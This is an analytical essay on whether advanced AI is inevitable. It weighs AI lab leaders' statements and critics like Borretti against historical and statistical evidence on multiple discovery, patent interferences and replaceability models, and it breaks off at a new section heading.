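# Multiple discovery and technological determinism as evidence on whether advanced AI is inevitable

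## What is being claimed when advanced AI is called inevitable?

People who call advanced AI inevitable claim that someone will build it. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at or above the level of experts. It is also called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence", though "superintelligence" usually means something well beyond any human. Many people who build AI hold some version of the claim, and so do some who fear it. They usually support it with the history of technology as well as facts about computers. In that history, several people often make the same invention at about the same time, inventions seem to arrive in a fixed order, and attempts to suppress a useful technology mostly seem to fail.

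A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. *Replaceability* is the chance that someone else would have done the same thing within a stated time if the actual inventor had not. *Technological determinism* is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. *Restraint* is a decision, by one actor alone or several in agreement, to delay, limit or give up a technology that looked feasible and valuable.

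### The argument from history

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They begin with a choice faced by Mechanize, the start-up they founded to work on automating jobs. It could build agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help people do them. They think this choice is false because autonomous agents are worth so much more than tools that somebody will build them. In their view, a developer can only hasten that or wait for others to do it.

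Barnett and colleagues start from what they call the tech tree. Each invention depends on earlier ones (no telescope before someone could grind lenses, no electric light before someone could generate electricity), and nobody chose these dependencies. If the tree governs what people can invent and when, inventions should appear soon after their prerequisites do, and often in more than one place. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also cite the sociologist Robert K.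 Merton, who held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that one-off discoveries are the ones that need explaining. Their example from AI is that, judging by the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Societies that had no contact with each other have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec empire in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. It had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, the number zero, money, a hereditary nobility and a tax bureaucracy. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution. They compare this to the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in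 cephalopods such as the octopus.

The paper also cites failed attempts to restrain technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and the policy collapsed within five years. Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples, but the paper argues that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades or longer to bring benefits. It claims that nobody manages to forgo a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else provides, and its main example is nuclear weapons. It puts AI in the same class because a machine could in principle do any task and a country without AI would fall far behind.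 It also predicts that AI will go beyond assisting people to working without them, as if a thousand robots cleaned a thousand rooms with nobody there, instead of a cleaner using a better vacuum in each room.

This is a plain form of technological determinism, and it has weaknesses that are visible even before checking the history. The examples of simultaneous invention only illustrate the claim, because even a long list leaves out the inventions that were possible for a century before anyone made them, and the ones nobody has made yet. The condition about quick and overwhelming advantages makes it possible to set aside the cases in which restraint held, and it's much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. The argument also includes the concession that bans can delay a technology. If so, people can still influence the date even when they can't change the outcome, and the date may be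 most of what they are arguing about.

### Five versions of the claim

"Advanced AI is inevitable" can mean at least five different things:

1. The eventual version: someone will build advanced AI at some time, with no date attached.
2. The near-term version: someone will build it soon, say within ten years.
3. The present-form version: when it comes, it will be roughly what companies are building now, which is to say very large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data and then work as general-purpose agents.
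4. The single-actor version: it will come whatever any one company or country does. This is a claim of high replaceability.
5. The agreement version: it will come even if the main actors agree to stop.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. If Hall had given up chemistry in 1885, the world would still have had the aluminium smelting process in 1886, because Héroult found it too. The case is therefore good evidence for a single-actor claim about aluminium. It is not evidence about what would have happened if the American and French governments had both banned the work and enforced the ban. Hall and Héroult were not bound by any such agreement, and their success doesn't show whether a third person, outside the ban, would have been both willing and able to find the process.

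The Aztec comparison has a similar limit. Two societies developed zero and tax collectors over ten millennia, which lends some support to the claim that advanced AI will be developed eventually, but almost none to the claim that it will be developed in the 2030s.

The eventual version could also be true while the near-term version is false, for example if an agreement held for thirty years and then collapsed. A claim of replaceability, that "someone else would have done it," therefore needs a stated period, because "within six months" means something very different from "within sixty years."

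An inevitability claim is stronger than a confident forecast because it implies that the outcome would follow from other choices too, not only from the ones people are likely to make. Someone can consistently think that advanced AI is very likely by 2030 because companies are choosing to build it, and that it is avoidable because they could choose not to.

### What the heads of AI laboratories say

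Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, states several of the five versions in a single paragraph of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", which is the eventual version. He adds that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, which is the single-actor version with a short period attached. He also writes that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

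That last sentence is close to the agreement version, but the agreement he imagines leaves out one side. He reaches the full version by also saying that he sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop, because the technology is valuable and there is no means of enforcement. The strongest claim in the paragraph therefore rests on a judgement about diplomacy and verification, and the invention of the transistor is not evidence for that judgement. He is less sure what form powerful AI will take. He expects it to resemble today's language models but allows that its architecture might be different.

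Amodei's view of timing has since changed. In January he called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits but still described a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". On this view, someone will build advanced AI, but people can choose how fast.

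Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a similar shift. According to the newsletter Obsolete, he told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", consciously paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes an accompanying post in which Altman adds that the limits could rise over time, as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow. This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 remark, because if people can set such a limit and keep to it, some things that are possible will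 not happen, at least for a while.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, treats the form of the technology as open. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) rejects the idea of a race to AGI and proposes systems that mostly keep to particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, with real limits on their autonomy. He concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may be able to develop faster. This matters for the present-form version of the claim, because competition could push developers towards general and autonomous systems even if most of them would prefer something narrower.

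Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. In a post quoted by Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, he calls the industry's habit of portraying it that way a "particular form of lazy thinking". He also says in the post that superintelligence is arriving soon. These statements are compatible because he is forecasting where the industry's default path leads and urging the industry to leave it.

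All of these people have a stake in the answer. A chief executive who believes that others would build advanced AI anyway has a ready reply when asked why his company is building it, and one who calls for limits may want rules that also bind his rivals. Their statements are good evidence of what the laboratories intend. They know less about what would happen if governments made the laboratories stop, and they disagree about it.

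### Sliding between the near and the distant future

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) objects to the word "inevitable" because it covers the entire future of humanity, and over so long a time almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of thermodynamics. A speaker can therefore use agreement about the distant future to justify acting now, for example by arguing that we should build superintelligence today because humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since one is going to die someday, one might as well die now. He suggests replacing the word with "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years.

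This is a good correction and has no drawbacks. It requires anyone who makes the claim to choose a value for *n*, so that the evidence can be judged against a specific claim. Ten thousand years of parallel development may be relevant if *n* is 1,000, but it is nearly useless if *n* is 10.

Borretti argues that superintelligence is not 10-inevitable. He writes that two companies in one city lead the field, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and that they draw on a small pool of people who move between them and other employers. Only the United States and China are competing to build it. He considers the spread of nuclear weapons a safer prediction at the time when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

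Concentration of this kind does count against the agreement version, because a few parties can reach and police an agreement more easily than many can. It leaves the single-actor version standing. One of Borretti's own observations even helps that version: the leading companies took up the same methods in the same years, from scaling up the initial training on text to the later work on reasoning models, as one would expect if each could stand in for the other. (These are not clean multiples, though. When researchers carry ideas from one employer to the next, the inventions are not independent.)

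Borretti answers the argument that China would carry on alone by saying that if Western governments can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can China's. Here he and Amodei disagree about whether rival governments would come to see the danger in the same way and then trust one another to act on it, not about technology. Borretti's reply assumes that superintelligence ends in disaster for whoever builds it. A government that expected to keep control of its own systems would not have that reason to stop.

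### Rival readings of the history of technology

Borretti remarks that the trends people cite as evidence for superintelligence would equally support other futures, such as one in which people upload their minds to computers. Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, examine this problem at length in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but reach different conclusions, while strong skeptics think such predictions are worth little.

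The paper finds that three questions, not technical facts about AI, separate these camps: whether intelligence without a biological basis is possible (and whether we could recognise it), how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether new ideas will keep outpacing the bottlenecks that slow innovation.

Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis disagree about whether technological progress as a whole is exponential. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, grants that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argues that each technology is succeeded by one that grows faster, so overall progress is exponential. Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve and that we may be in the middle of it. The middle of an S-curve looks much the same as an exponential to people living through it, so more data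 from the past will not easily settle the disagreement. Modis's method can also underestimate where growth will stop. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%; in the United States the figure is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that no scientific proof can settle any of the three questions. This seems too strong for the first question. They report a skeptical argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu that systems which learn from human behaviour will not do better than humans. Wang wrote his post just after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude. Giella notes that many regarded this as the hardest open problem in mathematics. Philosophers can still dispute whether that is genuine intelligence, but whether AI is advanced depends on what work it can do, and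 mathematicians can check a proof line by line regardless of who or what wrote it.

A correct proof of that kind is evidence for the near-term version of the claim, but it doesn't show that advanced AI would arrive if people made different choices. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes AGI is coming regardless has a strong reason to get there first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, the main cause will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. No such race drove Hall and Héroult in 1886, since neither knew the other existed. AI companies, however, watch each other closely. When two of them reach the same result within months, the cause may be that the prerequisites were available or that the companies were racing each other. If they were racing, a company that slowed down might slow its rivals too.

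## How often are discoveries and inventions made more than once?

A list of examples such as aluminium smelting and the jet engine, however long, can't show how often people make the same invention independently. For a long time, writers on multiples mostly just collected examples. Studies that measure multiples as a share of a total are fewer and more recent, and their results range from 0.02% to more than half.

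### The lists

In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples. According to AcaWiki's summary, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know it in advance, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. They also expected further research to lengthen the list considerably (quoted in the online magazine Heleo). Later lists were longer. The sociologist Robert Merton, cited by Barnett and colleagues, worked with 264 multiples in 1961. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand.

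The idea behind the lists, that discoveries come in multiples, has itself been rediscovered many times. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had noticed it, and he thought the repetition fitting. He went further than they did and claimed that *singletons*, discoveries made only once, are what needs explaining. In a 1961 passage quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that even apparent singletons are in principle multiples.

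His reasoning is clearest in the case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other people later made them again. If Cavendish had published, they would have read his results and worked on something else, and the discoveries would now look like singletons. So a discovery with one known author may be one that others would have made too if it had not been published. This is a fair point, and any count of completed multiples will therefore miss some. But it also makes Merton's claim very hard to refute, since a defender can explain away every singleton the same way.

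None of the lists gives a rate. Ogburn and Thomas didn't count the discoveries that only one person had made. Their 148 multiples would be about 15% of the total if people had made 1,000 comparable discoveries by 1922, but about 0.15% if people had made 100,000. Neither growing list solves this problem, because finding more multiples doesn't reveal the total number of discoveries. The lists probably also overrepresent multiples that led to priority disputes, because the written records of those disputes made them easier to find.

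Merton also pointed out that historians know which scientists made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He therefore thought that discoveries were inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. If too few competent people worked on a problem, he wrote, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least within a given period.

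### Rates in science

The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several studies that count cases against a known total. The oldest is a survey that Warren Hagstrom ran in spring 1966 and published in 1974. He asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them, which scientists now call being scooped. Of those who replied, 63% said it had happened at least once, and 16% said more than once.

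Those figures cover whole careers. Hagstrom also asked about current work, and 1.2% of respondents said that someone had already anticipated their project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, which implies about a 2.5% chance of being scooped over a whole one. This is consistent with the career figures, since a scientist who completed forty projects, each with a 2.5% chance of being scooped, would have about a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. The fact that most scientists have been scooped therefore doesn't show that most discoveries are multiples.

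Surveys depend on what scientists remember and what they count as the same result. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2020) instead used archive records from structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins by passing X-rays through crystals. When a team has a model that fits its data, it normally submits the model to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the team publishes. The archive therefore has dated records of work finished before publication, including work by teams that came second. Hill and Stein could see when two teams had separately finished work on closely related proteins, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. This is the best of the scientific estimates because the archive is nearly complete and confidentiality makes copying harder. However, it covers only one field, in which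 the questions are unusually uniform.

Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new words instead. They built a dictionary of technical terms from papers on evolutionary medicine published between 1991 and 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for terms that were not in it. They found 3,488 new terms that authors used again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. This probably overstates the rate of multiple discovery, because the same author may have written the papers, and two authors who borrow a word from another field may not have had the same idea about it. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is plausible here too.

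Michaël Bikard (2020) searched a much larger literature, the 29.3 million papers in the medical database PubMed. He looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together in the same bracket, which is how people often credit two teams with one finding. He found 10,927 pairs, or fewer than four for every 10,000 papers. To qualify, each paper needed at least five citations, and Bikard needed the full text of at least three papers that cited both. The pairs are useful as a collection of well-attested multiples, but the rate is close to meaningless because nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met these requirements.

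### Rates in patents

Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, allowing a couple of years for each decision, and finds about one decision for every 5,000 successful applications, or 0.02%.

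Clancy overcounts in one respect, because he treats every decision as a real multiple even though the office sometimes ruled that the two inventions did not conflict. In other respects his figure is bound to be too low. For example, an inventor who finds that someone else has already patented the idea will often drop it, so there is no second application to compare.

Another set of records from the same office suggests a much higher rate. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) took 1.4 million patents from 1999 to 2007 and checked whether examiners later cited them in rejecting someone else's application as not new. Between 2008 and 2017, examiners cited about 14% of the patents this way. Many of these rejections were partial, and an applicant can still get a patent by narrowing a claim. Clancy adjusts for this using Frakes and Wasserman (2014), who found that 56% of applications were rejected for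 lack of novelty at some point and 32% failed altogether. Even if lack of novelty caused every failure, at most 57% (32/56) of the applications rejected for it ultimately failed, which would reduce the 14% to at most 8%.

At most about 8% of patented inventions seem to have had a close repeat within the following decade. Clancy rightly doesn't put much weight on this number. It leaves out people who would have reinvented something but found the patent first, and it includes people who knew the patent well and tried to get a slightly altered version past the examiner.

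### Major inventions

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay for the newsletter Construction Physics, examined how often inventions that changed history were made more than once. He took the inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, about 190 in all, and looked for three kinds of parallel work on each.

- Someone else had described the idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, though he probably never built one and the materials of the time would almost certainly have defeated him.
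- Someone else had made a serious attempt. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, which was the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch got it to work.
- Someone else had succeeded or nearly succeeded, as Joseph Swan did with the light bulb. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others.

Potter found parallel work of some kind for 105 of the 190 inventions (55%), and a parallel success or near success for 72 of the 190 (38%). The rate did not clearly change between 1800 and 1970, although parallel successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century. The rate was much the same for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

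Potter's findings are the strongest support in the literature for the argument from simultaneous invention, but they are much weaker than the claim people often base on them. Potter found no parallel effort for 85 of the inventions and no parallel success for 118. Some of those may be multiples that publication cut short, as Merton would have said, but there are too many to treat as rare exceptions. The 105 inventions that did have a parallel effort also include cases like the transistor, where the parallel was a drawing from decades earlier.

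Like any list of multiples, Potter's sample also leaves out *nulltons*, the discoveries that people could have made in a given period but did not. The 55% is therefore the share of successful inventions that were made more than once. The tech-tree argument depends on a different figure, the chance that an invention will appear once its prerequisites exist.

### Papers that displace the same predecessor

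Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim on a far larger scale, with more than 40 million journal articles from 1900 to 2020. Nobody could read that many, so they used an index based on citations, the D-index, to find papers that had taken over from an earlier one. For any given paper, suppose that *i* later papers cite it but nothing in its reference list, that *j* later papers cite both it and something in the list, and that *k* later papers cite something in the list but not the paper itself. Then:

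*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If 90 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite it together with its references and 100 cite only the references, *D* is (90 − 10)/200, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper and have mostly stopped citing its references. Such scores are rare, and 70% of papers score zero or less. On average, one reference draws about 40% of the citations that a paper's references receive, so in practice a paper gets a high score by overtaking that one reference. Li and colleagues say that such a paper "displaces" the reference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix, which scores 0.88, displaced a paper from the same year in which Linus Pauling and Robert Corey had proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA.

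Li and colleagues then took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped those that had displaced the same predecessor. They treat the papers in each group as multiple discoveries. If breakthroughs were unconnected events, each with the same small chance of happening, the group sizes would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups almost never occur. Instead, they found a long tail, with a few very large groups. Merton's cases, Simonton's cases and the protein structures had the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, though they allow that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

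But two papers can displace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery. Another of their examples is Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, a founding work of chaos theory, which displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection in a layer of fluid. If someone else had displaced Rayleigh's paper with a better theory of convection, the index would group that paper with Lorenz's, even though the discoveries were different. To check that high-scoring papers stay close to the subject of the reference they displace, Li and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields. The paper and the reference shared a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for papers chosen at random. But fields such as molecular biology are enormous, and in the other 38% of cases the two were in different fields.

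The grouping also doesn't establish independence, because it doesn't require two papers to be close in time or their authors to be unaware of each other. Li and colleagues offer Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper as an independent proposal of the double helix, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they published. The long tail suggests that discoveries influence one another, since a promising line of work attracts many researchers. Li and colleagues measured how breakthroughs cluster around earlier work, which is not a rate of independent discovery.

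### Why the rates differ so much

The studies with a usable total measured rather different things:

| Source of the estimate | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patent interferences | Two applications with substantially the same claims | 0.02% |
| Hagstrom | A scientist's own report of being scooped | about 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | Separate work on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
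| Painter and colleagues | The same new term in the same year | 5.6% |
| Later patent rejections | A failed application within about a decade | at most 8% |
| Potter, successes | A second version that worked or nearly worked | 38% |
| Potter, any parallel | A workable description, an attempt or a success | 55% |

Much of the gap between the top and the bottom of the table comes from how important the inventions are. Most patents and papers are minor, and few people race to produce them. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as how much others had already written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. The more promising proteins attracted more teams. In their main data, the cluster of related proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical cluster.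 Potter similarly explains his high rates by saying that many people will work on a problem as obvious as rusting steel, and because they have the same materials and techniques, they tend to arrive at similar answers.

People can see in advance that advanced AI would be important, so Potter's figures are a closer guide to it than the rate for protein structures. But his figures may be inflated, because historians have spent far more effort looking for rivals to Edison than for rivals to the inventor of a minor valve. This difference in effort probably explains part of the gap between 3% and 55%.

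The telephone, an important invention by any standard, shows that the count also depends on what one means by "the same". On 14 February 1876, Bell's application reached the patent office a few hours before Gray's caveat, a notice that Gray was working on an invention and intended to patent it. Both men had the idea of sending speech by electric current, but neither had yet sent intelligible speech along a wire, which Bell first did the following month. They had therefore both invented the telephone by that day only if the idea counts as the invention. Potter found Gray hard to classify and thought his work could pass as either a serious attempt or a mere description. Either way, Gray's work helps to put the telephone among the 105 inventions with some parallel, but it doesn't put the telephone among the 72 with a parallel success.

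Bikard observes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery, whereas a patent system must reward only one. Bell's company and Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's work, spent millions of dollars fighting over who should get that reward before Bell's side won in 1879. Bikard also notes that some pairs of matching papers are more alike than others, and the same is true of machines. Gustaf de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons built one in 1884, but they were different types.

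Almost any discovery or invention counts as a multiple if it is described broadly enough. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes how nineteenth-century inventors already knew that a flying machine would need lifting surfaces, propulsion and steering. In that sense, dozens of people were inventing the aeroplane. Most of the huge number of ways to arrange those parts did not fly, and the Wright brothers found one that did because they were much better than their competitors at learning from tests. Multiples under a broad description are evidence that someone will eventually build something of that general kind, but they are much weaker evidence for the present-form version of the inevitability claim, which is about a particular design.

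Independence is harder to establish than sameness, because it depends on what people knew. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Peter Durand seems simply to have taken Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food and patented it in another country. Potter tried to exclude cases like these, but he generally took historians' word for it when they called two efforts independent. The case of Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace is less clear-cut. Each arrived at natural selection without the other's help, but, as Kevin Kelly notes in *Progression of the Inevitable*, both did so after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Without that book, they might not both have made the discovery.

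Patent records suggest that ignorance of earlier work explains only a small part of the overlap. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent, but then began to publish them after 18 months. Later applications that clashed with pending ones became only 5% to 15% less common, according to a 2020 study by Lück and colleagues that Clancy describes. Some applicants whose claims clashed after the change presumably hadn't searched the published applications, and others may have been adapting an invention they knew about.

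Bell and Gray also knew they were rivals. Both had been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire at once. Some writers have accused Bell of seeing Gray's confidential filing and borrowing from it, which Bell denied. Even if Bell was honest, the rivalry may have led each man to work faster, or on a different problem, than he would have alone. The telephone is still good evidence that more than one person could have invented it in the 1870s, but it is less certain that Gray would have filed in February 1876 without Bell.

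A 2026 dispute in mathematics raises the same difficulties. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from that month, reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

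On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blowup, also made with a great deal of help from AI, and theirs needs no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Both results are correct, but it is unclear whether they are a multiple. If Buckmaster's account is right, OpenAI's proof depended on a lead from the other team. If OpenAI's account is right, two groups reached closely related results within months of each other, and someone compiling a list of multiples would still have to decide whether blowup with a force and blowup without one are the same discovery.

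## If one inventor had stopped, would someone else have made the invention?

Counts of multiples cover people who reached the same result at about the same time. Whether an inventor was replaceable also depends on people who would have reached it later, and there is rarely any record of them. After Hall and Héroult showed how to smelt aluminium, nobody had a reason to work out the same process in 1895. To estimate how much later an invention would have come without its inventor, researchers have to extrapolate from nearly simultaneous discoveries, or find periods when one group of scientists could not read what another had published.

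### Adding up a small yearly chance

Clancy extrapolates with simple arithmetic. Suppose a project takes a scientist one year, and there is a 2% to 3% chance in that year that someone else publishes the same result first. Now suppose the scientist drops the project, and the chance of someone else publishing stays the same every year. If that yearly chance is *p*, the chance that nobody has published the result after *n* years is

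(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the chance that the result is still missing after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If *p* is 3%, the chance is 54%. So if a typical paper's author had given up, probably nobody else would have found the result within 20 years.

Clancy thinks even these figures overstate how replaceable scientists are, because research often takes longer than a year. If the 2% to 3% covers a two-year project, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery within 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%. For important work he tries a yearly chance of 10%, which lowers the chance of nobody making it to 12%. Nobody has measured that 10%. Clancy chose it to show how much the answer changes when several times as many people are looking for an idea.

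The same formula gives the chance that a substitute would have turned up within shorter periods:

| Yearly chance | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 3% | 6% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |

Even if there is a 10% chance each year that someone else will make the invention, an inventor who quits will more often than not delay it by over five years. Someone else is therefore likely to make it within a generation, but unlikely to do so within a four-year presidential term.

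All of this assumes that the yearly chance never changes. Clancy points out that it might rise as other people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as a field moves on to other questions. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year, only 8% of abandoned discoveries are still missing after 20 years, compared with 67% if it stays at 2%. If it starts at 2.5% and shrinks by a tenth every year, about 78% are never made.

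The claim that every discovery is eventually inevitable depends on assuming that the chance of someone making it stays constant from year to year, however small that chance is. If people lose interest fast enough, the chance shrinks and the discovery might never happen.

### Discoveries that nobody makes

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, and later Simonton, used a model that also covers nulltons. Price pictured 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grab one at random. Several hands land on some apples, one hand lands on many others, and many get none. If the apples are discoveries, and each has *m* discoverers on average, the chance that a given discovery has exactly *k* discoverers follows the Poisson distribution:

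*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ*e*⁻ᵐ / *k*!

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (with 0! equal to 1). When *m* is 1, as in the orchard, 37% of the possible discoveries go unmade, 37% are made by one person each, and 26% are made by two or more people. The model has no geniuses and no idea is riper than any other, so multiples appear only because many pickers work without seeing each other. Multiples can therefore be common even when more than a third of the discoveries within reach are missed.

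A picker is replaceable if at least one other picker grabbed the same apple. Pickers choose independently, so removing one doesn't change what the others do, and the chance that he is replaceable is 1 − *e*⁻ᵐ. This is also the share of all apples that somebody picks. When *m* is 1, both are 63%.

The counts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* can serve as a worked example: 72 of Potter's 190 inventions had a parallel success or near success, and 118 did not. Nobody can count the nulltons directly, so the calculation has to start from inventions that somebody did make. Among those, the Poisson share with a single inventor is

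*m* / (*e*ᵐ − 1)

This equals 118/190 when *m* is about 0.89. The chance that a comparable invention had no inventor is therefore *e*⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or about 41%. If a given inventor had stopped, someone else would have made the invention about 59% of the time. At that rate, about 323 inventions could have been made, of which people made 190 and missed about 133.

The 59% is higher than Potter's 38% because it is a share of inventors, not inventions. On these assumptions, about 286 people or teams made the 190 inventions, and 168 of them worked on one of the 72 multiples. Joseph Swan counts as much as Thomas Edison in that 168. If we count only the one inventor whom history credits with each invention, the record contains a substitute for 38% of them. Neither figure includes people who would have made the invention later if the first inventor had kept quiet.

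The 59% is an illustration and should not be quoted as a measurement. Potter's list contains only famous inventions, and ordinary ones probably had fewer substitutes. The figure also doesn't refer to a fixed period, because the parallel efforts he counted could be months or many years apart. It also depends on what counts as a parallel. His looser count of 105 inventions with any parallel work raises *m* to about 1.44 and replaceability to 76%, but it treats people like Lilienfeld, who only described a transistor, as substitutes for those who built one.

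The model also fits the evidence badly, because it can't produce the long tail that Li and colleagues found. That tail is what one would expect if some discoveries attract far more people than others. (Real inventors aren't blindfolded either, and a crowd around one problem may draw in more people or put them off.)

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 94 inventions have 2.5 successful inventors each on average, and another 1,090 have 0.1 each. People would then make about 190 inventions, 72 of them multiples, which is what Potter found. But they would miss about 990, or 84% of the total, instead of 41%. An inventor of one of the 94 popular inventions would have a substitute 92% of the time, compared with about 10% of the time for an inventor of one of the others.

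Potter's count is therefore very weak evidence of how many inventions people missed, and the average replaceability of inventors can be badly wrong for any particular one. It matters much more how many other people were working on the same problem.

### When scientists could not read each other's work

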